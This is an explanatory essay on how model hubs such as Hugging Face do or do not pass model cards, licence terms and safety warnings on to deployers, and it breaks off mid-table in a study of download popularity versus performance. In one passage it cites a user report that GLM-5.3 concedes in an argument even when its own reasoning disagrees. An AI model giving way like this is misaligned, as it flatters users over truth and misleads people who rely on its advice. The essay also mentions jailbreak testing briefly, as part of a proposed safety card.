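# Do model hubs pass safety information on to the people who deploy models?

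## How a model travels from a hub to a product

A model hub is a public website where people can download trained AI models. The largest, Hugging Face, belongs to a company of the same name, which counts over 2 million models on it. These models are open-weight, meaning that people can download the trained parameters even if the developer hasn't published the code or training data. Uploaders range from Google and Alibaba to individuals working alone. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a model from the hub in a product or service.

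Most deployers did not help train the model they use, so they learn how it behaves from their own tests or somebody else's. The safety information a hub could pass on to them consists of evaluation results, known failure modes and limits on use. Hugging Face has a place for all of these. Whether they reach the deployer depends partly on which files contain them and whether those files move with the model.

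### What a repository contains

Every model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder that keeps a record of each change to its files. Google's repository for Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model that takes in text and images and produces text, has the usual contents. The files in *gemma-4-31B* total 62.6 GB, nearly all of it in two files of weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. A configuration file of about 4 kB records the model's structure, such as how many layers it has. Tokenizer files, about 32 MB in total, hold the rules for cutting text into pieces that the model can process. The model card is a text file named README.md that takes up 26.7 kB, about one part in 2.3 million of the repository, and describes the model's uses, training, test results and limits.

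Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes the two parts of the card. The first is a block of structured fields for the language, licence, training datasets, task and base model (the model this one was built from, if any). The second is free text, which appears below the fields. The site uses the fields to produce the licence label on the model's page, the search filters and most of the tags under the model's name. The fields and the download and like counts that the site adds together form the hub metadata. The free text mostly has no effect until a person reads it.

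Of the three kinds of safety information, evaluation results and the licence have structured fields, and the hub displays the evaluation results in a box on the page. Known failure modes have no field, so an uploader can only describe them in prose. The nearest thing to a structured warning is a tag for models that are not suitable for all audiences, which puts a message on the page that visitors must click through.

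### Where model cards come from

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card in a 2018 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, where she wrote the *Model Card Guidebook* with Ezi Ozoani and Marissa Gerchick in 2022. The guidebook describes the card as a single document for developers, students, policymakers, ethicists and people affected by a model, but does not list deployers by name. It acknowledges that writing one document for so many readers is difficult.

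The guide came with a template, Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*. Its core sections cover the model's details (including its licence), uses, "Bias, Risks, and Limitations", training data, evaluation and environmental impact. The uses section should name what the model is not fit for, but under the template's instructions, writers should leave licence terms out of that section and refer to the licence itself. A deployer who wants to know what not to do with a model therefore has to read both the model card and the licence.

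Several sections of the model card are marked "optional", including the technical specifications, glossary and citation. "Downstream Use" and "Societal Impact Assessment" matter more to a deployer, but they are also optional. The first explains how the model behaves once somebody has fine-tuned it or plugged it into an app. The second is where a developer would report tests for child safety, privacy, violence and non-consensual intimate imagery. "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" is not marked optional, but the whole card is voluntary. According to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, cards "are not a requirement when publishing models".

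### What a visitor sees

A model's page opens with a header. For Qwen3.5-9B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, the header shows the name, about 1,290 likes, tags for the task, software library and file format, the licence (Apache 2.0) and a "Use this model" button. Each file in the file list is marked "Safe", which refers to a scan for malicious code, not to how the model behaves.

The page for Gemma 4 31B follows the same plan. It gives ready-to-paste loading instructions for four programs. One of them, vLLM, takes one line to install and another to start a server that answers requests. The card in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* begins with the licence and a description of what the model can do, then gives tables of its architecture and benchmark scores. Code samples, recommended settings and an account of the training data come next. The safety evaluation follows all of these, and the limitations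 and risks come later still. The page also reports 803,209 downloads in the previous month, which counts requests for files, not people.

Google DeepMind notes above the benchmark table that the scores are for the instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow requests. But the loading commands on this page fetch the pre-trained version, so even a careful reader could copy a command and get a model that the scores do not apply to.

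The same card lists a score of 61.3% for Gemma 4 31B on MedXPertQA MM, a test of medical questions with images. A company planning a clinical assistant would want to know that the model got nearly four in ten questions wrong.

On failure modes, Google DeepMind warns that its models "may generate incorrect or outdated factual statements", which is true of language models in general and gives a deployer little to act on. A more specific report appears on the page of *GLM-5.3*, a large model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026. One user opened a discussion there titled "Model concedes even when its reasoning shows disagreement". One user's observation is no substitute for a test, but someone building an advice tool would want to know about it. The report is in the discussion area, which is separate from the model card.

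GLM-5.3 is also an example of a limit on use. Its licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word, with one added condition. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company blog post on the release, a business that sells access to the model as a service must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds 10 billion dollars over any twelve consecutive months. The licence tag in the hub metadata for *GLM-5.3* (2026) is only "other", so people who sort models by that tag can tell that the terms are unusual but have to open the licence to find out how.

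### From the page to the product

The standard way to load a model is through Transformers, Hugging Face's software library. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the user needs one line of code, which calls a function named `from_pretrained` with the model's name in brackets. The library reads the configuration, builds a model of the right shape filled with random numbers, and then replaces those numbers with the downloaded weights. A similar line fetches the tokenizer. Hugging Face describes the function's download as the model's "weights and configuration", and the guide never mentions the model card. The model runs equally well without the card, which presumably stays on the hub.

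The same guide does cover protection against malicious files. The function loads a secure file format instead of an older, insecure one whenever the repository offers both. If a model comes with its own program code, the user has to set an option called `trust_remote_code` before the library will load it. Hugging Face has thus built protection into the loading step, where a user can hardly miss it. The guide describes no similar check on what the model might do once it is running.

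A deployer can also copy the whole repository, including the card. Hugging Face's *Downloading models* lists several ways to do this, including a download command and Git, the version-control tool that most programmers use. It also describes how to attach a repository to a computer as if it were a local folder. The computer then downloads only the data that a program reads, so the card appears in the folder but isn't downloaded until someone opens it.

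Many repositories hold the same weights in several formats, so downloading a whole repository wastes disk space. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* therefore shows how to filter a download. One of its examples takes only the configuration files, which omits the model card, and another includes Markdown files, the card's file type. When an engineer filters a download to save disk space, the filter also determines whether the card is included.

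In the forum thread *Files required for offline running*, a developer wanted to build a model into a container, a sealed bundle of software that runs on a server, so that the server would not have to download the model each time. The repository held three versions of the weights, each over 1 GB. The developer asked which files were necessary and listed the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer settings and the vocabulary as candidates. The list did not include the model card, which is unsurprising because the question was about what the model needs in order to load.

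Some software does fetch the card. Sentence Transformers, a library that turns sentences into lists of numbers for use in search, used to download entire repositories. *[refactor] model loading* (Aarsen, 2023) changed it to download only the files it needs, still including README.md, which contains the card. A log of one load shows README.md as one of eleven files. The user sees only a progress bar with the file's name, while the text is saved to a storage folder on the disk, where the user would have to look for it.

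Once the files are on the deployer's own machines, `from_pretrained` can load them from a local folder, so nobody on the team needs to visit the hub again. If nobody does, the team will miss later corrections to the model card and the link that Hugging Face places on a model's page when the developer announces a newer version.

### Four points of loss

A developer's knowledge about a model can fail to influence a deployer in four ways. Nobody may write it down, the deployer may not see it while choosing a model, it may be lost when someone copies or modifies the model, or the deployer may read it and ignore it. These failures need different remedies. For example, a more complete model card helps with the first but doesn't help a deployer whose software never fetches the card.

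Writing about risks takes effort and often a second person. Hugging Face's template assigns "Bias" and "Risks" to someone skilled in analysing how technology and society interact, such as a lawyer or an ethicist, and a lone uploader is unlikely to have one at hand. When Hugging Face studied how people use cards, the section on bias, risks and limitations ranked second among those that readers look at first, and participants also named it as the hardest or longest to write. Some cards have no text at all. For *Echo*, the uploader jaxreissner gave a licence, a base model, a language and a dataset, and the page displays these labels alongside a notice that the content of README.md is empty. The model has no likes, so this example shows only that the hub allows blank cards, not that they are common among models people use.

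A deployer choosing a model can narrow the search by task, language, library, licence, dataset or base model, but not by known failures. Some deployers may not open a model's page. Hugging Face's loading guide shows how to "quickly try out several different models" by running the same line of code three times with a different model name each time. A developer who works this way compares the models' outputs without seeing the model cards, unless a model is gated and its files stay locked until the user accepts conditions.

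Copying a model can strip out its legal terms as easily as its warnings. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 allows almost any use, provided that the licence text and notices stay with the copies. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, a post about a smaller Gemma 4 model, namton1727 pointed out that the hub metadata named the licence but the repository did not contain its text, and asked Google to add it. The file list for Gemma 4 31B shows no licence file either, whereas Qwen includes the full licence with Qwen3.5-9B. Warnings can also be lost when someone modifies a model. A derivative model, made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or re-uploading another, gets its own repository and its own card. If its maker fills in the base model field, the page links back to the original, but the new card includes the original's warnings only if the maker copies them across.

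The last kind of loss occurs when a deployer reads all the safety information and changes nothing. Google DeepMind encourages developers who use Gemma to add content safeguards suited to their product, but the loading command works the same whether or not they do. This loss is also the hardest to detect from outside. A researcher can count empty cards and missing licence files in the hub's public data, but to learn whether a warning changed a product, someone has to ask the people who built it or watch them work.

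## Four views of whether the system works

How much these losses matter depends on which models they affect and on what a deployer would have done with the missing information. Optimists say that the models most people use do have cards, and that shared templates improve those cards over time. Some researchers reply that the cards contain too little safety information, and that even this gets lost when people copy a model. Two law professors who studied disclosure in other fields concluded that giving people information seldom works. Open-source advocates object to any use restrictions in licences, however well a hub passes them on.

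### Documentation follows use

An empty card, such as Echo's, harms nobody as long as nobody deploys the model. Documentation matters for the models that people build into products, and those nearly always have a card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cards on 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, even though the hub did not require them.

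Custom, rather than rules, seems to have made model cards common. Hugging Face noted in its 2022 guidebook that many large organisations had already made the cards standard practice, and that others had built tools for hosting and generating them. The company also tried to make cards easier to write. Its template comes with a software library, and a separate creator tool lets people fill in a card without programming and helps teams divide up the sections.

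Heavy use could plausibly improve a card, because a popular model has more readers and some of them complain. When namton1727 asked Google to add the missing licence text to a Gemma repository, the request was public and Google had a reputation to protect. A model with ten users would seldom attract that kind of attention. Readers can discuss a card and suggest changes on the hub, so the card can improve after the developer has moved on.

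The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that cards exist. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between downloads and the amount of safety vocabulary in the documentation of their 500 models. This weakens the optimists' case but doesn't refute it, because all 500 models were already popular, and the comparison cannot show whether popular models have better cards than the other two million.

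Not every popular model comes from a large company with staff to write its card. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) looked at the ten most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2023. A Brazilian PhD student had uploaded one of them, a fine-tuned version of a Facebook speech recognition model.

### Cards say too little about safety

Chae and colleagues, who work at two Korean universities and the technology company Naver, accept that model cards are common. Their paper, published at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, is a position paper, so it argues for a course of action as well as reporting results. One of their two complaints is that developers rely on broad disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, without saying what they tested, what went wrong or when the safeguards start to fail. A deployer cannot check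 such a warning or plan around it.

The other complaint is about where a model's behaviour comes from. Developers often train a new model on text that an older model wrote, or have an older model grade the new one's answers. The new model can pick up the older one's habits, including which requests it refuses. Chae and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage problem", because developers rarely disclose these influences in any standard form. The base model field in the hub metadata doesn't solve this problem, since a model can learn from another's output without sharing any of its weights.

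Chae and colleagues want developers to revise the model card, the acceptable use policy and the licence so that each supports the others. The model card informs deployers, but it cannot forbid anything or settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. The acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids, sets a norm but generally has no legal force unless the licence includes it. The licence has legal force, but the usual permissive licences do not allow limits on use.

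The proposed first layer is a "safety card". The developer would list the models that influenced this one and how, then describe each stage of safety training and whether people or another AI system supplied the feedback. A table of observed behaviour comes closest to what a deployer needs. It has rows for a direct harmful request, the same request reworded, a role-play, a conversation that escalates over several turns, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. In a sample entry, the model refuses 95% of direct harmful requests. The developer would also give the test's size and date, and whether a person or a model judged the answers.

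Further sections of the safety card cover known failure modes, which developers are told to describe specifically, and risks that nobody has tested. Chae and colleagues suggest that hubs could store the whole card as structured metadata, which would give failure modes their own field. Hugging Face has no such field. Benchmark scores would be optional because, they argue, a deployer cannot interpret them without knowing what shaped the model. Someone choosing between two models might well disagree, because scores are easier to compare than the models' histories.

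The proposal also covers derivative models, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards and a warning that was accurate for the base model may be wrong for the new one. Under the template's rules, the maker of a derivative could refer to the original safety card but not copy it word for word, and would have to repeat the safety tests after any significant change. This is more demanding than asking people to pass the old card along, and more expensive, especially for someone who fine-tunes a model as a hobby.

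For the other two layers, Chae and colleagues redraft Apache 2.0, the most widely used licence for these models. They attach the use policy Meta wrote for Llama 4 and let the licensor end the licence if a user seriously breaches it. Apache 2.0 requires people who pass on modified software to keep the credits in a file called NOTICE, if the original has one. In the redraft, the model card replaces that file, and anyone who distributes a modified model must state in a card that they changed it.

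This clause covers the card's "attribution notices", the lines that credit the original developer. Someone could comply by copying those lines and announcing the change, even if they left out every safety warning.

Chae and colleagues respond to several objections, including one about the burden of disclosure. They argue that disclosure burdens skilled readers less than it burdens consumers, and that a weak voluntary system may lead to stricter regulation. They also argue that a voluntary system lets developers match the amount of detail to the risk.

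A second objection is that developers write their own cards and have an incentive to present their models favourably. The authors concede this, but think that selective disclosure becomes harder when the card, the policy and the licence have to be consistent. That seems a modest safeguard, because the same developer writes or chooses all three. They also recommend outside audits, checks by the hub and benchmarks run by the community. These would be stronger safeguards, since they don't depend on the developer's honesty.

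Enforcement is harder because a licensor may not know who has broken the terms, may lack the money to sue, and may face a user in another country. Chae and colleagues therefore suggest measures that don't rely on the courts. Users would acknowledge the safety information before downloading, the community would report violations, and hubs would give well-documented models badges or better placement. Hubs could also delist models that people repeatedly misuse. Hubs would have to do nearly all of this work. A developer could adopt the safety card on its own, but the card would be just another voluntary document without Hugging Face's cooperation.

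No one yet knows whether the three layers would reduce misuse. Chae and colleagues propose comparing misuse rates across models and running experiments on how developers behave, but they expect cause and effect to be hard to establish.

### Disclosure is the wrong tool

A better card helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, think this rarely happens. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010; published in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in 2011) examines laws that require the better-informed party to give the other standard information, then leave the decision to the other. American law uses this technique for mortgages, surgery, online shopping and police questioning. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred such requirements in the statutes of three states and reviewed other researchers'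 studies of whether disclosure requirements work. They concluded that the technique fails regularly because of problems with the technique itself.

One view is that disclosure works only if every step succeeds. The lawmaker has to pick the right information, the discloser has to assemble it and present it clearly, and the reader has to notice it, understand it and use it well.

The reader's link is the most likely to fail. The Miranda warning, which American police must give to tell suspects their rights, averages 96 words. One researcher whom Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite estimated that people can take in fewer than 75. A shorter warning would omit something that somebody needs, but a complete list of a drug's side effects can be accurate without telling a patient what to worry about. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give the example of aspirin, whose possible side effects include hepatitis, stomach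 bleeding and life-threatening allergic reactions.

They also describe a problem that they say nobody had noticed before, which they call accumulation. Lawmakers consider each disclosure separately, but a reader faces all of them at once, along with everything else in life. The same problem arises on a hub. The card for Gemma 4 31B is about as long as 4,000 words of prose, so an engineer comparing five models with cards of that length would have the equivalent of about 20,000 words to read, plus the licences.

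Disclosures also tend to grow, because people add an item after each new scandal and rarely remove one. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that required information wastes time and crowds out more useful information. The expense weighs most on small organisations, which pay about as much as large ones to collect the data. Lawmakers may also feel that they have dealt with a problem when they have only described it.

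Only some of this applies directly to model cards, which are mostly voluntary. The passages about readers apply fully if deployers read the way consumers do, but those about what tempts lawmakers apply to a hub's template writers only by analogy.

The 2010 article left room for exceptions. Restaurants in Los Angeles post a hygiene grade in the window, and studies suggest that customers respond and kitchens get cleaner. Ben-Shahar (2014) was blunter in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) advised policymakers to decide which problems need a serious response and then work out what would help.

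Ben-Shahar and Schneider offer no single replacement, but they think people mostly want advice rather than data. They suggest ratings from other users, expert reviews, and defaults that steer people towards a sensible choice while leaving them free to reject it. In some cases they would accept an outright ban. Hugging Face's preference for the safer file format is one such default. A default for a model's behaviour would be much harder to design, because the right behaviour depends on the product.

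Robert Gorwa, a political scientist, and Michael Veale, a legal scholar, look at what the hub itself can do. They see hubs as rule-makers that shape how the public uses AI by deciding which models to host and how easy they are to use. A hub has several options between hosting a model freely and removing it. It can switch off the demo on the model's page or the button that deploys the model to a cloud service. It can also require an account, show the model less prominently, or make users accept terms and give contact details before they download it.

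In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face, a language model he had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, said the model could stay if Kilcher added disclaimers and switched off both the demo and one-click deployment, so he evidently did not think disclaimers would be enough. Staff later blocked access altogether. One of Delangue's colleagues wrote that the staff could not find a licence or a gate that would ensure people used the model only for research.

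Gorwa and Veale doubt that extra obstacles achieve much on their own. Anyone who can still download a model can run it elsewhere, and they say that asking for contact details may be "friction theatre" because hubs did not verify them. They also think that hubs lack the staff to judge every model and that software cannot yet do it for them. Among other things, they propose an "evidence pack", a standard form for reporting a model that would set out what proof a hub needs before it acts. They are mainly concerned with harmful models and deliberate misuse, but the form could also help honest deployers, because a report like the one about GLM-5.3 giving way in arguments would come with enough evidence for others to check it.

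### Are deployers better readers than consumers?

Chae and colleagues respond to the case against disclosure by arguing that nutrition labels and privacy notices are for ordinary consumers, whereas model cards and licences are for people with technical skill. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had already granted part of this, since they accept that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it. The typical reader of a disclosure in their account is facing a cancer diagnosis or a mortgage for the first time, and an engineer who has chosen twenty models for a bank is much better placed to use a disclosure than that reader.

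Expertise doesn't guarantee that information gets through, however. In a footnote, Ben-Shahar and Schneider mention the continuing education of doctors, which has a discouraging record despite many reasons to expect it to work. The parallel is loose, because doctors don't consult a training course before a decision as they would a document, but it shows that professionals can ignore information about their own field.

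Many deployers may not be experts. Gorwa and Veale describe how Hugging Face courted less technical customers in 2023. It advertised one product as a way to "deploy models in minutes" on its own servers. Another let customers train and deploy a model by uploading a dataset, without writing any code. Products like these attract the people least able to interpret a safety table, and let them deploy a model before they have had much reason to look for one.

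Skill with software is also different from skill in judging harm. An engineer who would need a lawyer or an ethicist to write the bias and risk sections of a model card may struggle to apply them to a product. The developer who asked which files a container needed was technically capable but did not list the model card among them.

The reply is therefore strongest for teams that choose models often, understand their product's risks and test before release, and weakest for customers drawn in by one-click deployment. Chae and colleagues cite no study of deployers showing which group is larger. They concede that a card should contain a limited number of well-chosen items, enough to alert the reader, but their own template has more than a hundred boxes to tick.

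### Restrictions on use should not travel

The views so far assume that deployers ought to receive limits on use. Much of the open-source movement disagrees. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the definition that most of the software industry uses to decide which licences count as open source. Its *Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) has ten criteria, and the sixth rules out any licence that bars people from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. The stated reason is that the organisation wants commercial users to join the community, and such restrictions would keep them out.

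Restrictions can also outlast their purpose. The University of California, Berkeley, once released an electronic design program under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. After apartheid ended, people who had acquired the program under that licence still had to include the ban in every version they made. A model's licence could likewise carry an outdated restriction through a long line of derivatives, each of which might add its own.

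Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, goes further in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He puts the freedom to run a program for any purpose first among the four freedoms he thinks users deserve. He predicts that limits on use would achieve little of what they are meant to and could wreck the free software community. A licence that forbids fraud is unlikely to stop a fraudster, but a careful company will pay lawyers to read every clause and may avoid the model if any clause is unclear.

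Some model licences support this. Gorwa and Veale found that the licence for Falcon 180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi, forbade using it to harm "living beings in any way", which, read literally, could rule out pest control. The licence for the Chinese model Baichuan 2 was available only in Chinese and required users to obey Chinese law. A company that combines several models would have to comply with all their licences.

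The Open Source Initiative let supporters of restrictions respond in *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, a webinar in its series on AI. The abstract describes openness as a core value that does not by itself deal with negligent or malicious use. OpenRAIL is a family of licences that allow people to use, change and sell a model except for listed purposes, such as trying to predict who will commit a crime. Responsible AI Licenses, the group behind the licences, accepts that they are not open source under the established definition but still calls them "open". Gorwa and Veale cite a count in which OpenRAIL's share of model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 0.54% to 9.81% between September 2022 and January 2023.

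The disagreement extends to how users give consent. Chae and colleagues want people to acknowledge safety information before they download a model. The Open Source Initiative's tenth criterion prohibits licences that depend on an explicit gesture such as clicking "I agree", because people also share software through channels, and run it on machines, that cannot show a pop-up. A server that loads a model through a line of code is one example. The rule applies to licences, so a hub can still require acknowledgement before a download, but that requirement does not carry over when somebody copies the files elsewhere.

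The Open Source Initiative still lets a licence warn users about export laws and remind them to obey the law, as long as it does not make compliance a condition of the licence. A developer could likewise state in the model card that a model is unfit for medical advice without forbidding that use. For a well-meaning deployer, the warning may be as useful as a ban. But this approach depends on people reading the cards, so every doubt that Ben-Shahar and Schneider raise applies here too.

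### Where the views part

Some of this is a dispute about values, and no survey will decide whether people should be free to run a model for any purpose. Much of the rest turns on facts:

- How do people choose a model? If they go by download counts, or try several models in code without opening the pages, even an excellent card has little chance to influence them.
- Do evaluation results reach the person choosing? Scores are the nearest thing on a hub to a restaurant's hygiene grade. If deployers miss or misread those, they are unlikely to do better with a long account of a model's training.
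- What do cards say about risks, and do popular models say more? The optimists need the answer to be yes, at least when they compare heavily used models with the rest.
- What do people lose when they fine-tune, compress or re-upload a model? If warnings disappear at the first copy, improving the original card helps only those who download the original.
- Do licence restrictions survive the same journey? Supporters of use policies need them to arrive intact and with legal force. If they don't, Stallman's prediction that they achieve little looks sound, whatever one thinks of freedom to run software.
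- What do hubs and laws require people to pass on? Custom may be enough if the most-used models are already well documented. If they are not, the choice is between requiring better documents and changing what a hub lets people do without reading any.

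## How people choose a model: downloads, likes and other reasons

Download counts and likes are much easier to compare than model cards. A developer who sees that one model has 800,000 downloads a month and another has 900 may conclude that thousands of people have tried the first one and found it sound. That conclusion would be reasonable if the download count were a count of people, and if those people chose well.

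### What the download count measures

A repository often holds many weight files, so counting every file request could record dozens of downloads for one user. Hugging Face therefore counts requests for only one file, or a few, per model. According to its *Models Download Stats*, this is usually the configuration file, `config.json`, and each request for it counts as one download. The makers of a software library can choose other files for models that work with their library.

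The model card is not among the default files, so reading it does not add to the download count, even when an engineer reads it carefully and rejects the model. Loading the model adds one to the count, whether or not the engineer has opened the card.

The hub counts a HEAD request as a download, although the request retrieves only a file's details and not the file itself. A program can therefore raise the count just by checking whether its saved copy is up to date. For GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers, the hub counts every file, so someone who copies a whole repository registers several downloads.

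Download counts also include repeat downloads by the same user. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that the figures "are not deduplicated by user". Publishers can buy detailed request logs, an add-on to the company's Enterprise Plus plan, to find out how many separate users a model has. These logs cover only the publisher's own models, so a deployer comparing models from several publishers has only the raw counts.

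Download counts can be misleading. Suppose a software project tests its code every night on 20 temporary machines, and each machine requests the model's configuration file once, which counts as a download. Over 30 nights, the project adds 600 downloads. Suppose also that 50 companies choose the same model that month, and that each downloads it once and then runs it from its own servers. The page shows 650 downloads, 92% of them from a test whose output nobody uses. In the second month, all 50 companies are still running the model, but the page shows 600 downloads, all from the test.

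Counting each user only once a day would help. If the hub recognised the test project's 20 machines as one user, the project would drop to 30 downloads a month, and the companies would lead by 50 to 30 in the first month. After six months, the project would be ahead again, by 180 to 50.

Automated tests inflate download counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OPT-125M, a small language model that few people use. The automated tests for vLLM, a program for running models on a server, download it repeatedly.

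Other practices lower the download count. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that a large deployment can register as a single download if the company copies the model to its own machines and never downloads it again. Cloud services may also keep their own copies for customers, and some users get their models from other hubs, such as ModelScope.

Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models running on other companies' servers. By January 2026, about a month after its release, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash accounted for 27.2% of the text that open models processed on OpenRouter, without a matching rise in downloads from Hugging Face. Meta's Llama models, by contrast, still had the second-highest download total in March 2026, although their share on OpenRouter had fallen to zero by August 2025. OpenRouter is an imperfect check because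 its figures covered only the ten busiest open models each month, and Longpre and colleagues consider its users and its selection of models too narrow to represent the whole field. Lambert and Brand think the different measures agree on the broad trends, but the measures can differ enormously for any one model.

### How concentrated downloads are

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to the company's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The dropped models, more than half of those on Hugging Face, therefore hardly matter to a study of deployers.

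The most-downloaded models are an even smaller group. The researchers took the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models appeared week after week, so the combined list had only 2,875 models, about one in 650 of those on the hub, but they accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

For some results, the researchers made a further correction and counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. They reasoned that old software keeps fetching old models without putting them to real use. The correction probably removes a lot of noise, but it also excludes downloads by any company that still relies on a two-year-old model and downloads it again for each new server.

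With this filter, concentration fell after 2022 as individuals and online communities began to publish popular models, then rose again in 2025. Among models from the last year of the data, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. It repackages other developers' models so that they run more easily and doesn't train its own, so many users first find a model in a repository other than the original developer's.

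Lambert and Brand covered a smaller set, about 1,500 of the main language models released since ChatGPT. They screened the daily download counts for abnormal spikes, but only for data up to July 2025, and used raw counts for later months. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family had 942.1 million downloads, about 46% of the total for all the models they followed. In February 2026 alone, six small Qwen3 models and their quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory, had 32.9 million downloads. That was slightly more than the combined total for six organisations, including OpenAI, Mistral and Nvidia.

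Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters received about three-quarters of the downloads in this dataset. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and developers load it more often in automated tests. Raw download counts therefore partly reflect how convenient a model is for testing software.

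To correct for this, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same number of days after release. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, compared with 500,000 for the tenth-ranked model in its size class, so it scored 4.8. The method changes the order considerably. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, less than a fifth as many as Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a model roughly one-sixtieth of its size. But 180 days after release, it had more than 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its class. A deployer with the hardware for a large model would learn more from that ratio than from the download count on the model's page.

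Downloads are so concentrated that better safety information on the cards of a few thousand models would cover about half of them. This supports the optimists' argument that documentation matters most where use is heaviest. The success of lmstudio-community complicates this, because its users see a repackager's page instead of the original developer's.

### What practitioners say they look at

Download and like counts don't show why people chose a model, so some researchers have asked users. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 Hugging Face users for 30 to 45 minutes each. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the hub had about 60,000 models at the time and most of the participants worked with language models far smaller than today's.

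The participants described a similar process. They decided whether an existing model would suit the task, chose candidates, adapted and tested them, and then deployed one. Popularity mattered most when they were choosing candidates. Almost all of them called it important, and one said that a model with many downloads "could be a good start point to try". Another thought that popular models tended to be better maintained. Several looked for models trained on suitable data, for example in the right language, and they commonly preferred models from large technology companies.

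Engineers seem to have used popularity mostly to make a shortlist. They then relied on their own tests, downloading a few models, fine-tuning them on their own data and comparing the results. Popularity still has a lot of influence, because engineers never test a model that doesn't make the list.

Ten of the 12 complained that documentation lacked details, and nine said that a model's actual performance often differed from what its developer claimed. In their own data, the researchers found that the language model SpanBERT had no model card, although it was the ninth most-downloaded model on the hub, with 6.9 million downloads a month.

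Only three participants raised security or privacy risks, and one said new users struggle to tell what a model is suitable for. None of the four steps is a review of known harms. The participants wanted better model cards, but mainly to reproduce results, estimate costs and get the model running. Two also wanted clear licences.

The interviewees were also not typical deployers. Jiang and colleagues found them by contacting the users who had uploaded the most models, and those who agreed to talk had uploaded between 4 and 2,500 each. People with that much experience probably test more carefully than a small business deploying its first model.

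The risks section ranked second in Hugging Face's *User Studies*, which is a more encouraging result, but this 2022 survey had only eight respondents. Two were machine learning engineers, and the others included a lawyer, an executive assistant and a research intern. They ranked the sections in roughly the order in which the survey listed them, so the risks section may have ranked high partly because it was listed early.

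In the same study, Hugging Face also asked a more open question about what people need to know about a model. Three respondents mentioned its task or field, two its training data and two how to use it in code. Respondents also mentioned bias, limitations and the licence. But Hugging Face did not observe whether they read the risks section when choosing a real model, or whether a warning ever made them pick a different one. Jiang and colleagues did not observe people at work either, so neither study shows how often a warning changes a decision.

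### Do popular models perform better?

If engineers shortlist models by popularity, it matters whether popular models perform well. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Hubs and Beyond* using sentiment analysis, the task of sorting text into positive, negative and neutral. They took the 500 most downloaded of the 1,207 suitable models they found on Hugging Face.

They tested the models on tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news. To see whether difficulty mattered, they trained a separate model, RoBERTa, on each dataset and labelled items as easy, ambiguous or hard according to how confidently and consistently it learned them. The financial set had too few ambiguous or hard items to use. They ran each of the 500 models twice, once as published and once after fine-tuning it on the dataset in question, and scored each run by F1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and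 is higher when a model finds more of the items in a category and wrongly includes fewer others.

Kadasi and colleagues then compared the models' order by popularity with their order by F1, using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. A positive value therefore means that more downloads go with better performance. In the table, italics mark results that are not statistically significant.

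| Test items | Downloads, as published | Downloads, after fine-tuning | Likes, as published | Likes, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, easy | 0.270 | *−0.089* | 0.164 | −0.143 |
| Tweets, ambiguous | 0.241 | −0.145 | 0.130 | −0.165 |
| Tweets, hard | *0.085* | 0.147 | *0.071* | 0.161 |
| Reviews, easy | 0.255 | −0.125 | 0.136 | −0.177 |
| Reviews, ambiguous | 0.243 | −0.142 | 0.147 | −0.181 |
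| Reviews, hard | 0.241 | 0.206 | 0.156 | 0.259 |
| Financial news, easy | 0.196 | *−0.069* | 0.187 | *−0.074* |

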